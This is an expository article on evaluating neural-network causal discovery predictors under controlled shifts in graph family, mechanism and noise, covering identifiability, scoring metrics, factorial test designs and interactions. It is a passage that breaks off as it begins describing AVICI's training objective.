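# Testing learned predictors under controlled distribution shift: graph family, functional form and noise model

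## Predicting a causal graph from a table of data

Causal discovery is the task of working out, from a table of data, which variables directly cause which others. Each row of the table is an observation, such as one patient or one cell, and each column is a variable. The output is a graph with an arrow from every cause to each of its direct effects. Statisticians have been writing algorithms for this task for more than thirty years. A newer approach trains a neural network to do it. Researchers write a program that generates causal graphs and simulates data from them, train the network on thousands of simulated tables paired with their graphs, and then apply it to a table whose graph is unknown. The trained network is called a *learned predictor*, and the program that produces its training data is called the *generator*.

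The tables scientists care about do not come from the generator. To find out how much that matters, researchers change the generator between training and testing, one part at a time or several together, and compare the scores. To interpret such a test, readers need to know something about what a generator contains, which graphs can be inferred from a table, and which predictions score well.

### A three-variable model by hand

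A structural causal model is a recipe for data. It has a graph without cycles, a function for each variable, and a noise term for each variable. In the most common form the noise is simply added:

$$x_j = f_j(x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}) + \varepsilon_j$$

Here pa(*j*) is the set of *parents* of variable *j*, meaning its direct causes. The function $f_j$, called the *mechanism*, turns the parents' values into a value for $x_j$. The noise $\varepsilon_j$ covers everything else that affects $x_j$, and the noise terms are independent of one another.

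Take the chain $x_1 \to x_2 \to x_3$ with these equations:

$$x_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = 2x_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad x_3 = x_2^2 + \varepsilon_3$$

Let each noise term follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. To make a row, draw three noise values and work along the arrows. If the draws are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, then $x_1$ is 0.5, $x_2$ is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and $x_3$ is 0.64 + 0.1 = 0.74. Two more rows go the same way:

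| ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | 2.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A causal discovery method receives only the three right-hand columns and has to return the two arrows.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, also split a model into a graph, mechanisms and noise distributions. Replacing the square with a sine changes only a mechanism, drawing $\varepsilon_2$ from a uniform distribution changes only the noise, and making $x_3$ depend on $x_1$ instead of $x_2$ changes only the graph. However, a variable that gains a parent also needs a new function, because a function needs one input per parent. So when researchers hold "the mechanism" fixed across two sets of graphs, they fix the family from which the generator draws its functions,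 not the individual functions, which differ from table to table anyway.

### Graph families, mechanisms and noise

A graph family is a random procedure for generating graphs. *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the AVICI model, uses five. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every possible edge appears independently with the same probability, so most nodes have a similar number of neighbours. A scale-free graph grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to earlier nodes that already have many links, which produces a few heavily connected hubs. The Watts–Strogatz procedure starts with a regular lattice and rewires some edges (30 percent on average in AVICI's tests) to random nodes, which adds long-range shortcuts to tight local clusters. The stochastic block model divides the nodes into communities and makes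 edges between communities rarer than edges within them. The geometric procedure scatters the nodes over a square and joins any two that are closer than a set radius.

Some of these procedures produce undirected edges. Lorch and colleagues orient them by ordering the nodes and pointing every edge from earlier to later, which also rules out cycles. *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) also builds its graphs in order, then shuffles the nodes so that a column's position in the table doesn't reveal its node's place in that order. Researchers keep adding graph families, and the generator behind *FoundCause* (2026) also draws star-shaped graphs, deep graphs with a single root, and graphs with the feed-forward loops found in gene regulation.

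The simplest mechanism is linear, a weighted sum of the parents plus a constant. For smooth nonlinear functions many generators use random Fourier features, which add up cosine waves with random directions and offsets:

$$f(x) = b + c\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{M}}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m \cos\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\ell}\,\omega_m\cdot x + \delta_m\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_m$ and directions $\omega_m$ are drawn from Gaussians, and the offsets $\delta_m$ are drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. Lorch and colleagues use $M = 100$ waves. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function varies, and the output scale $c$ sets its amplitude. Deng and colleagues add Chebyshev mechanisms, which are weighted sums of the Chebyshev polynomials (1, $x$, $2x^2-1$, $4x^3-3x$ and so on). A post-nonlinear mechanism applies an invertible function $g$ after the noise is added, so that $x_j = g(f(x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}) + \varepsilon_j)$.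 Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, use the cube for $g$ and a neural network with random weights for the nonlinear $f$.

Noise distributions differ mostly in their tails. Uniform noise has no tails, because its values are spread evenly over a fixed interval and never fall outside it. Gaussian tails thin out fast. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and Cauchy noise has tails so heavy that its mean and variance do not exist, so a column can contain a few enormous values. The noise may also be heteroscedastic, meaning that its spread depends on the causes. Lorch and colleagues write this as $x_j = f_j(x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}) + h_j(x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)})\,\varepsilon_j$, where $h_j$ is a random positive function. In the hand-made example, $x_2$ would scatter widely around $2x_1$ for some values of $x_1$ and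 stay close to it for others.

### Training on simulated pairs

The generator draws a graph *G*, then mechanisms and noise, then a table *D*, and training uses the pair (*D*, *G*) as one example. For a table with *d* variables the network outputs a *d*-by-*d* grid of probabilities, one for each possible arrow. Lorch and colleagues adjust the network's parameters $\phi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{G}\,\mathbb{E}_{D\mid G}\big[\log q(G; f_\phi(D))\big],$$

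the average log-probability $q$ that the output $f_\phi(D)$ assigns to the true graph. Since their $q$ treats the arrows as independent, the objective rewards a high probability wherever an arrow exists and a low one wherever it does not.

Ke and colleagues show that training of this kind leads a network with unlimited capacity to output the conditional distribution of the graph given the data *under the generator*. This result explains most of what a shift test can find, because a fully trained predictor gives the right probabilities for tables from its own generator, but the training objective does not constrain its output on tables that the generator would never produce.

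The method needs many examples. Montagna and colleagues typically train on 15,000 tables of 1,500 rows each, and Deng and colleagues on 2,000 tables of 200 rows. Lorch and colleagues run 300,000 training steps while 128 processors keep replacing old tables with new ones. Real data cannot supply nearly this many examples. The best-known real benchmark, the Sachs dataset, has 853 measurements of 11 proteins and one graph that biologists agreed on, so it provides only one training example. Ke and colleagues call it infeasible to collect enough diverse real data with known causes, and Lorch and colleagues add that a believed graph may be incomplete or may change as knowledge improves. The newest predictors still learn from simulation. *FoundCause* uses only synthetic models, and *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) trains on models with random graphs, random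 noise distributions and mechanisms made from random neural networks.

Older methods analyse one table at a time and need no training set:

- PC keeps an edge between two variables if they stay dependent whatever other variables one conditions on, then orients as many edges as the pattern of independences allows.
- GES (greedy equivalence search) starts from an empty graph, adds edges while a penalised measure of fit improves, and then removes edges while it improves further.
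- LiNGAM assumes linear mechanisms with non-Gaussian noise and finds the graph by independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals.
- NOTEARS replaces the search over separate graphs with continuous optimisation of a matrix of edge weights, under a smooth constraint that excludes cycles.

Researchers using these methods make assumptions by choosing the algorithm, but as Montagna and colleagues point out, those using a learned predictor make them by choosing the training data.

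### Which graphs the data can reveal

Some tables do not determine the causal graph, however many rows they have. A class of models is *identifiable* if the distribution of the data is compatible with only one graph in that class. The restriction to a class is essential because, as Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) note in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, with unrestricted functions and noise every distribution fits many graphs, including every fully connected one.

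Without such restrictions, a method can recover at most the *Markov equivalence class*, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, where two unconnected causes point at a common effect. The chain $x_1 \to x_2 \to x_3$, its reversal, and the fork $x_1 \leftarrow x_2 \to x_3$ are all in the same class. The collider $x_1 \to x_2 \leftarrow x_3$ is in a different class, because $x_1$ and $x_3$ are independent but become dependent after conditioning on $x_2$.

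Linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise are the standard case in which the data determine no more than this. In the hand-made example, the first arrow is $x_2 = 2x_1 + \varepsilon_2$, where $x_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ both have variance 1, so $x_2$ has variance 5. The reversed model is $x_1 = 0.4\,x_2 + \tilde\varepsilon$, where $\tilde\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with variance 0.2. It gives $x_1$ a variance of 0.16 × 5 + 0.2 = 1 and a covariance with $x_2$ of 0.4 × 5 = 2, the same as before. Variances and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, so the two models produce identically distributed data and no method can tell them apart.

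Any of several extra assumptions can determine the causal direction. One is that all noise variances are equal. The forward model has noise variances 1 and 1 while the backward model has 5 and 0.2, so only the forward model qualifies. Peters and colleagues cite a theorem that extends this to graphs of any size. They also warn that changing a variable's units changes its noise variance, which makes the assumption hard to defend for most real data. A second assumption is that the noise is non-Gaussian. If either $x_1$ or $\varepsilon_2$ is non-Gaussian, no backward linear equation has independent noise. The theorem behind LiNGAM extends this result to any linear model without cycles whose noise terms are all non-Gaussian.

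Nonlinearity can also make an arrow's direction identifiable. When the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, only a linear mechanism permits an additive-noise model in the reverse direction, so the second arrow's direction can be identified from the square in $x_3 = x_2^2 + \varepsilon_3$. The first arrow's direction in the hand-made model remains ambiguous because the chain and the fork fit the data equally well. Changing $\varepsilon_2$ to uniform noise would rule out the fork. Peters and colleagues show that exceptions among nonlinear additive-noise models are rare. For a fixed mechanism and noise distribution, under mild conditions, the cause distributions that allow a reversal lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all continuous distributions is infinite-dimensional. Post-nonlinear models are also identifiable apart from a short list of special cases.

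Identifiability limits how accurate a learned predictor can be. Montagna and colleagues observe that if a table fits every graph in an equivalence class equally well, the ideal output spreads probability evenly over that class. Giving each direction of an arrow probability 0.5 on linear Gaussian data is therefore correct, and a low score there is not evidence of fragility. Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by using uniform noise with linear mechanisms and Gaussian noise only with nonlinear ones. However, the identifiability theorems assume that the distribution is known exactly. With 200 rows, a nearly linear mechanism can be as hard to orient as a linear one.

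### Scores and their chance levels

Most papers on learned predictors report some of five scores. *Precision* is the share of predicted arrows that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true arrows that are predicted. F1 is their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. Computing F1 requires turning probabilities into arrows first, usually by keeping each arrow whose probability is above 0.5.

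Two other scores use the probabilities directly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen absent one. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all cut-offs. Random guessing gives an expected AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC of about the share of possible arrows that are true, which is low in a sparse graph. Some authors multiply these scores by 100.

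The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the prediction into the true graph, so lower is better. For two variables joined by one arrow, Montagna and colleagues use a coin flip as the baseline, which has an expected SHD of 0.5. For larger graphs, the expected SHD of a random guess depends on how many edges the guess contains.

To show how differently the scores behave, this example compares three predictions of a true graph with 30 variables and 60 arrows, out of 30 × 29 = 870 possible arrows. The first is a random graph with 60 arrows, the second is an empty graph, and the third finds every connected pair but has no information about direction. The third prediction gives both directions of each true edge the same probability and all other arrows zero. When only one direction is allowed, it picks one by coin flip.

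| Prediction | F1 | AUROC | AUPRC | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 60 arrows | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.07 | about 108 |
| Empty graph | 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 60 |
| All pairs found, directions unknown | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 30 |

A predictor can reach the AUROC of 0.96 in the bottom row without identifying the direction of any arrow, because nearly all the absent arrows are between unconnected pairs of variables and are easy to rank low. A high AUROC on a sparse graph therefore mostly reflects how well the predictor identifies which variables are connected.

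The Hamming distance has a different weakness. An empty graph gets a low distance when the true graph is sparse, because it makes only one error per true edge. Any other prediction has a distance equal to the number of true edges, minus the arrows it gets right, plus the edges it places between unconnected pairs. It beats the empty graph only if the correct arrows outnumber those spurious edges. A method that finds 30 of 60 true arrows and adds 35 spurious edges has a distance of 65, worse than the empty graph's 60, although its F1 is 0.48.

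A method can have high accuracy without finding any true arrows. Deng and colleagues ran several methods on a 20-variable dataset from SynTReN, a simulator of gene regulation, and reported accuracy, the share of all possible arrows whose presence or absence a method gets right. This is in effect a rescaled Hamming distance. NOTEARS had the highest accuracy, 94.75 percent, but an F1 of zero. These figures are consistent with a true graph of 20 arrows among 400 grid cells, with NOTEARS finding none of them and adding one false arrow. An empty graph would then have reached 95 percent. The pretrained AVICI model had a lower accuracy, 93 percent, but an F1 of 22 percent, which corresponds to four correct arrows.

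The structural intervention distance (SID) is a more practical measure because it counts how often the predicted graph can give a wrong forecast of an intervention's effect. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, define it over ordered pairs of variables (*i*, *j*). For each pair, one computes the effect on *j* of setting *i* to a chosen value, adjusting for the parents of *i* in the predicted graph. The SID is the number of pairs for which this can give a wrong answer, so it ranges from 0 to *d*(*d* − 1) for *d* variables. In their five-variable example, one predicted graph has an extra edge and another has a reversed edge, so both have a Hamming distance of 1. The graph with the extra edge still forecasts every intervention correctly and has an SID of 0, while the graph with the reversed edge has an SID of 8.

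The SID favours dense graphs because it is zero whenever the prediction contains the whole true graph. In the 30-variable case, a fully connected graph that respects the causal order would get a perfect SID of 0 but a Hamming distance of 375. The SID is also asymmetric, and *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) shows that averaging the two directions does not make it a proper distance. It is therefore better suited to comparing a prediction with the truth than to comparing two predictions. Lorch and colleagues report F1 alongside SHD and SID because F1 penalises both empty and overly dense graphs.

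Random guessing has a high expected F1 on small, dense graphs. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, derives this chance level for the easier task of finding connected pairs without their directions. If the true graph connects $m$ of $M$ possible pairs and a random guess connects $k$, the expected precision is $m/M$, the expected recall is $k/M$, and the expected F1 is $2km/(M(k+m))$. For example, five variables form ten pairs. If eight of them are connected, a random guess with seven edges has an expected precision of 0.80 and an expected recall of 0.70, and connecting every pair gives an F1 of 0.89.

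No such simple formula exists for the SID, so Petersen recommends drawing random graphs with as many edges as the method's predictions and scoring them against the same true graphs. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) follows this advice for the Hamming distance and reports how often the random graph does at least as well as the method. Matching the number of edges prevents a method from passing the comparison merely by predicting very few.

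## How a controlled shift test is laid out and read

A score on shifted data means little by itself, because an AUROC of 75 could be a drop from 95 or the best that any method can do on that kind of table. A shift test therefore always compares scores. The design of experiments is a statistical theory of such comparisons. In *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012) trace it back to agricultural trials.

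In that theory, a *factor* is something the experimenter varies, and a *level* is one of its settings. A shift test has three factors: the graph family, the mechanism and the noise model. In the simplest version, each has two levels, 0 if the component is the same in training and testing and 1 if it has shifted. A *cell* is one combination of levels, and its entry $Y_{gmn}$ is the average score over many generated tables, where $g$, $m$ and $n$ are the levels of the graph family, mechanism and noise model. For example, $Y_{011}$ is the average score when the mechanism and noise model have shifted but the graph family has not.

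### Four layouts

Three two-level factors give 2³ = 8 cells. The common layouts differ in which cells researchers fill and in the data they use to train the network.

| Layout | Training data | Cells tested |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | one combination | 000, 100, 010, 001 |
| Shifts in sequence | one combination | 000, 100, 110, 111 |
| All combinations | one combination | all eight |
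| Recombination | several combinations | the combinations left out of training |

Testing one factor at a time is useful because it separates the effects of different shifts, which can differ. In reinforcement learning, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shifts in different components of an environment produce different losses and even different rankings of the competing methods. However, this layout never applies two shifts together, so it can't show how they combine. *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a farmer who varies one thing at a time and so would never find out if manure helps some types of corn more than others.

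Adding shifts in sequence produces joint shifts. Lorch and colleagues add graph, mechanism and noise shifts in turn to the test data of one trained model. Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024) use the same order in *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* to test a network that chooses which variable to intervene on next. They replace Erdős–Rényi graphs with scale-free ones, then change the mechanisms as well, then also replace Gaussian noise with Gumbel noise, which is skewed. Their separate noise-only test uses heteroscedastic noise instead of Gumbel noise, so one can't use its result to work out how much Gumbel noise alone would have lowered performance.

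Filling all eight cells, which statisticians call a full factorial design, avoids such gaps. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) reviewed 100 simulation studies and found that those varying more than one factor most often used this design. It also uses data efficiently because, as the textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* explains, every comparison uses every observation. With 800 test tables, changing one factor at a time puts 200 tables in each cell, and each effect compares 200 tables with 200 others. The full design has only 100 tables per cell, but each factor's average effect compares 400 tables with 400 others. The drawback is that the number of cells grows quickly as levels are added. Five graph families, four mechanisms and four noise models already make 80 cells.

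In a recombination test, every component appears somewhere in training, and only the combination is new. Deng and colleagues test predictors this way, using familiar mechanisms and familiar noise in pairs that did not appear in training. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) ran an earlier test of this kind on images. Its training data included, for example, changes in brightness and changes in contrast, but never both in the same image. Augmenting the training images with learned models of the two changes raised performance on images with both changes by 5 to 35 percentage points over ordinary training.

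The difficulty of a recombination test depends on which combinations are missing from training. Let 0 and 1 now stand for two graph families, two mechanisms and two noise models. A training set made of cells 000, 011, 101 and 110 covers every component and every pair of components, so only the triples in the other four cells are new. A training set made of 001, 010, 101 and 110 also covers every component, but it never pairs mechanism 0 with noise 0 or mechanism 1 with noise 1, so a network could pass the first test and fail the second.

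### Effects and interactions

Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, give the definitions for three factors with two levels each. The effect of a single factor is a difference between two cells that agree in everything else. For the noise shift, with the graph at level *g* and the mechanism at level *m*, it is

$$\tau_{N\mid gm} = Y_{gm1} - Y_{gm0}.$$

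The single-factor shift of a one-at-a-time test is the case $\tau_{N\mid 00}$, in which nothing else has moved. The *main effect* averages over all four settings of the other two factors:

$$\tau_N = \tfrac14\left(\tau_{N\mid 00} + \tau_{N\mid 10} + \tau_{N\mid 01} + \tau_{N\mid 11}\right)$$

The interaction between mechanism and noise is the amount by which the noise effect changes once the mechanism has shifted:

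$$\tau_{MN\mid g} = Y_{g11} - Y_{g10} - Y_{g01} + Y_{g00}$$

The interaction between the functional-form and noise shifts equals their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. The three-way interaction is how much that quantity changes when the graph family shifts, $\tau_{GMN} = \tau_{MN\mid 1} - \tau_{MN\mid 0}$.

These AUROC scores, multiplied by 100, are invented to show the arithmetic. The additive prediction is 90 minus the single-factor drops of 4 for the graph, 15 for the mechanism and 10 for the noise, which gives 61.

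| Shifted components | Score | Additive prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | – | – |
| Graph | 86 | – | – |
| Mechanism | 75 | – | – |
| Noise | 80 | – | – |
| Graph + mechanism | 70 | 71 | −1 |
| Graph + noise | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| Mechanism + noise | 50 | 65 | −15 |
| All three | 44 | 61 | −17 |

The mechanism and noise shifts together lower the score by 15 more than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction is −15. When the graph is also shifted, their interaction is 44 − 70 − 76 + 86 = −16, so the three-way interaction is −1. A researcher who had tested one factor at a time would have expected a score of 61 on the fully shifted data, but the actual score, in the bottom row, is 44. Almost all of this shortfall of 17 comes from the interaction between the mechanism and noise shifts.

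The main effects are −4.75 for the graph, −23.25 for the mechanism and −17.75 for the noise. The noise figure averages −10, −10, −25 and −26, and describes none of the four cases well. Weighting the cases equally is only a convention. Zhao and Ding allow any weights, so the average can match the conditions one expects. If the graph family does not change and two thirds of future tables have an unfamiliar mechanism, the relevant noise effect is ⅓ × (−10) + ⅔ × (−25) = −20.

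Different papers may report interactions on different scales. Dasgupta and colleagues code the levels as −1 and +1 and divide every contrast by $2^{K-1}$, where *K* is the number of factors. For these eight scores, their formula gives a mechanism–noise interaction of −7.75, half the average of −15 and −16.

Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because they combine more cells, each with its own sampling error. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across tables and each cell has 25 tables, a cell average has a standard error of 2. A two-way interaction from four cells then has a standard error of 4, and the three-way interaction about 5.7. The −15 would be clearly distinguishable from zero, but the values of −1 would not.

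The size and sign of an interaction also depend on the scale of the score. The unshifted predictor scores 40 points above the chance level of 50. The mechanism shift leaves 25 of those points and the noise shift leaves 30. If each shift removed a fixed share of the margin over chance, both together would leave 40 × 0.625 × 0.75 = 18.75 points, for a predicted score of about 69 instead of the 65 predicted by adding the two losses. A joint score of 50 is well below both predictions, but a joint score of 67 would give an interaction of +2 on the additive scale and about −2 on the proportional scale.

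The additive prediction stops making sense near the chance level. If two shifts each cut the score from 90 to 60, adding the losses gives a predicted joint score of 30. A predictor reduced to guessing would score 50, so the interaction would be +20 simply because the score had little room to fall. Scores below 50, such as the 44 in the table, are possible when a pattern that marked true arrows in training marks absent ones in the shifted data, but one should not expect them.

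This matters for reading the largest study of joint shifts, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which compared 26 image classification methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Joint shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, the easier ones added little. A floor on the score could produce the same pattern. *Beyond Invariance* (2026) computed interactions for all 15 pairs of six factors in a multimodal learning problem and found 53.3 percent positive and 46.7 percent negative, or eight against seven. Neither study concerns causal graphs, but together they give reason to doubt that the effects of shifts simply add, or that joint shifts always do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

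### Why the order of the shifts matters

In the invented example, the noise shift causes a loss of 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes right after the mechanism shift. A sequential test records only one of these numbers. The table shows how three of the six possible orders divide the same total loss of 46 points.

| Order in which shifts are added | Graph | Mechanism | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
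| Graph, mechanism, noise | 4 | 16 | 26 |
| Mechanism, noise, graph | 6 | 15 | 25 |
| Noise, mechanism, graph | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| Average of all six orders | 4.8 | 23.3 | 17.8 |

Noise appears to be the main cause of the performance loss in the top row but only a minor cause when it comes first, even though the predictor and the data are the same. This is because the effect of the interaction is counted under whichever of the two interacting shifts comes later.

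Climate modellers have the same difficulty. Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, ask how much of the warmth of the Pliocene, about three million years ago, came from carbon dioxide and how much from smaller ice sheets. Changing one and then the other in a simulation gives an answer that depends on the order. Main effects do not depend on the order, but with three or more factors they need not add up to the total change. In the example they sum to −45.75 instead of −46. Averaging over all orders solves both problems. For the noise shift this gives

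$$\tfrac16\left(2\tau_{N\mid 00} + \tau_{N\mid 10} + \tau_{N\mid 01} + 2\tau_{N\mid 11}\right) = \tfrac16(-20-10-25-52) \approx -17.8.$$

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) derives the same average from game theory, where it is called the *Shapley value*, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The paper applies it to deployed models, for which data exist from before and after the change but from none of the mixed cases, so it estimates those by reweighting. A simulator can generate every mixed case directly. The average still requires all eight cells, though, and it splits each interaction equally among the shifts involved, while nothing in the data favors an equal split over any other. Reporting that noise causes a 10-point drop alone and a 25-point drop after a mechanism shift is more informative than reporting its Shapley value of 17.8.

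### Changing the test data or the training data

Researchers can create a mismatch between training and test data by changing either one. Lorch and colleagues and Annadani and colleagues keep the trained network and change the test data. This takes little compute, since one training run is enough for every cell, and it resembles a scientist downloading a published predictor and applying it to new measurements.

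Changing the test data also changes how hard the task is, which can make results misleading when identifiability changes. Suppose the unshifted tables have nonlinear mechanisms and uniform noise. Switching only to linear mechanisms, or only to Gaussian noise, leaves the graph identifiable apart from rare exceptions. Making both changes gives linear Gaussian data, from which the graph is no longer identifiable, so even an ideal predictor would show a negative interaction between the two shifts. The task can also become easier. In one domain, simulated gene expression, Lorch and colleagues saw better performance under some shifts than on data like the training data.

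Deng et al. and Jeon et al. instead keep the test data fixed and train a new network for each mismatch. In Jeon et al.'s test images, the values of each attribute, such as colour or size, are equally common, and the attributes are independent of each other. The shift comes from training images in which some values are missing, rare or tied to the label. Because the test data stay the same, the best attainable score is the same in every cell. The drawback is the retraining, since a full design needs eight networks, or 24 with three random seeds each. Jeon et al. trained over 100,000 models in all. Multiple seeds matter because networks trained on the same data differ by chance, and adding test tables does not average out that variation.

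Retraining does not remove every confounder, because some training sets are less informative than others regardless of the test data. A network trained only on linear Gaussian tables has no examples from which to learn how nonlinearity reveals direction, so it would do badly on nonlinear tables partly because its training was uninformative.

The two approaches also support different conclusions. Testing one network on eight kinds of data shows how far it can be trusted on data unlike its training data, while testing eight networks on one kind of data helps someone fix the generator of the training data. If the invented scores came from the second approach, correcting the noise model when all three components are wrong would raise the score from 44 to 70, a gain of 26 points, although a wrong noise model alone lowers the score by only 10.

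### Two controls

When the test data change, researchers need some way to separate a harder task from a failure to generalise. The most direct control is a network trained on the shifted data. Let $S(A \to B)$ be the score of a network trained on data of kind *A* and tested on kind *B*. The drop under a shift then splits into two parts:

$$S(A\to A) - S(A\to B) = \underbrace{S(A\to A) - S(B\to B)}_{\text{change in difficulty}} + \underbrace{S(B\to B) - S(A\to B)}_{\text{failure to generalise}}$$

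The score $S(B \to B)$ serves as a ceiling. To see how much it can alter the reading, add some equally invented ceilings to four of the cells:

| Shifted components | Original network | Network trained on the shifted data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Mechanism | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| Noise | 80 | 88 | 8 |
| Mechanism + noise | 50 | 63 | 13 |

The gaps add up exactly (5 + 8 = 13). The ceilings have an interaction of 63 − 80 − 88 + 90 = −15, the same as the original scores. In this case the whole interaction would come from the task, and the network's failures to generalise would be additive. Without the ceilings, a reader would probably have concluded that the network generalises especially badly when two things change at once.

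The retrained network that sets the ceiling needs the same architecture, number of tables and training time as the original, and even then a network trained on more varied data might beat it. When researchers fix the test data instead, they don't need to train an extra network for the ceiling, because the unshifted cell already has matching training and test data. In a recombination test, the training mixture spreads a fixed number of tables over several combinations, so each one gets fewer. Researchers can separate the effect of having fewer tables per combination from the effect of novelty by training another network on an equally broad mixture that includes the test combination.

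The other control is a method with no training phase, such as PC or GES. A mismatch with the training data cannot affect its score, so a fall means either that the test tables are harder or that they violate the method's assumptions. LiNGAM, for example, will score worse on nonlinear mechanisms even where the graph is identifiable. PC doesn't use nonlinearity to orient arrows, so its score can stay flat when nonlinearity makes more arrows identifiable and the attainable score rises. A fall shared by several methods with different assumptions is better evidence of a harder task than a fall in any one of them. Tuning a method's settings on shifted tables can weaken this control, because the method has then in a sense trained on them.

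Untrained methods also help in choosing a tool, since a predictor that loses 20 points under a shift may still be the best one available if PC scores lower on the same tables. Annadani and colleagues use an untrained control that picks its interventions at random. They score every strategy by the graph that an AVICI network infers from the resulting data, so a shift can lower the score by affecting the network, the strategy or both. Comparing with random choice partly corrects for this. Under heteroscedastic noise, the random strategy came close to the trained one.

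### A shift has no common unit

In the invented example, the predictor loses 15 points under the mechanism shift and 10 under the noise shift. Each result comes from one particular change, and the two changes may not be equally large, so the difference doesn't show that the predictor is more sensitive to mechanisms than to noise.

Papers use the term "mechanism shift" for quite different changes. In Lorch and colleagues' main tests, a mechanism shift keeps the function family and draws its parameters from the tails of the training distribution and from unseen ranges, such as new length scales for random Fourier features. In Deng and colleagues' tests, it changes the family itself, for example from Chebyshev polynomials to random Fourier features. Good performance on steeper curves of a familiar kind is weak evidence of good performance on a new kind of curve. Lorch and colleagues' noise shift,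 unlike their mechanism shift, does introduce new families, replacing Gaussian noise with heteroscedastic Laplace and Cauchy noise.

A new graph family can also introduce unintended changes. If one family produces 60 arrows among 30 variables and another produces 120, the chance level of AUPRC doubles from 0.07 to 0.14, and each variable has twice as many parents on average. A difference in scores could then reflect the density of the arrows instead of their arrangement.

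Changing the functional form can also change the signal strength, which is easier to overlook. In the hand-made model's equation $x_2 = 2x_1 + \varepsilon_2$, the cause contributes 4 of the total variance of 5, or 80 percent. Replacing $2x_1$ with $\sin(x_1)$ reduces the cause's contribution to 0.43 out of 1.43, about 30 percent, so the arrow is harder to find partly because it is weaker. The comparison isolates the shape of the function only if the sine is multiplied by 3.04, which restores the variance of 4.

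Noise shifts need the same adjustment. With the original linear mechanism, uniform noise between −1 and 1 has a variance of ⅓ and raises the cause's share to 92 percent, while Laplace noise with scale 1 has a variance of 2 and lowers it to 67 percent. Cauchy noise has no variance, so researchers would have to match another measure of spread, such as the range that contains the middle half of the values.

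Statistical distance between the training and test distributions is a poor common unit for comparing shifts. Zhang and colleagues point out that a component's contribution to the change in the data can differ greatly from its contribution to the change in performance. Some shifts have no effect on a given model, and some improve its score.

A model's performance at one shift strength does not determine its performance at others, even when the type of shift stays the same. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with varying amounts of added noise or rotation. Models that did better under mild shifts did not necessarily do better under slightly stronger ones. Training on strongly shifted images also protected against milder shifts when the shift was noise, but not always when it was rotation. A two-level design therefore measures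 effects and interactions only at the levels chosen.

A researcher can avoid the problem by comparing two predictors with the same training data under the same shift, whatever its size, or by changing one parameter, such as the length scale, in steps and plotting the score. Graph families have no ready-made steps of this kind because there is no natural midpoint between an Erdős–Rényi graph and a scale-free one. One substitute is to mix the two families in the training data and vary the proportion.

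## AVICI, 2022: one trained model, three shifts added in combination

Lorch and colleagues began the practice of shifting a causal simulator's graph family, mechanisms and noise, and then combining the shifts, with their AVICI model. Earlier predictors of this kind handled only narrow cases, such as pairs of variables or mechanisms that never change from table to table. AVICI accepts tables of any size, and other researchers have since reused its simulated data as a benchmark. In *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (2024), for example, AVICI infers the graph and a second network infers the functions. All the competing methods there start from the same AVICI graphs, so the comparison tests only how well they infer the functions.

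### The objective and the network

The name AVICI comes from "amortized variational inference for causal discovery". "Amortized" means that researchers pay the cost of training once and can then analyse each new table in seconds. The ideal output for a table *D* is the posterior $p(G \mid D)$, the probability of each graph given the table. Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between this posterior and the network's output:

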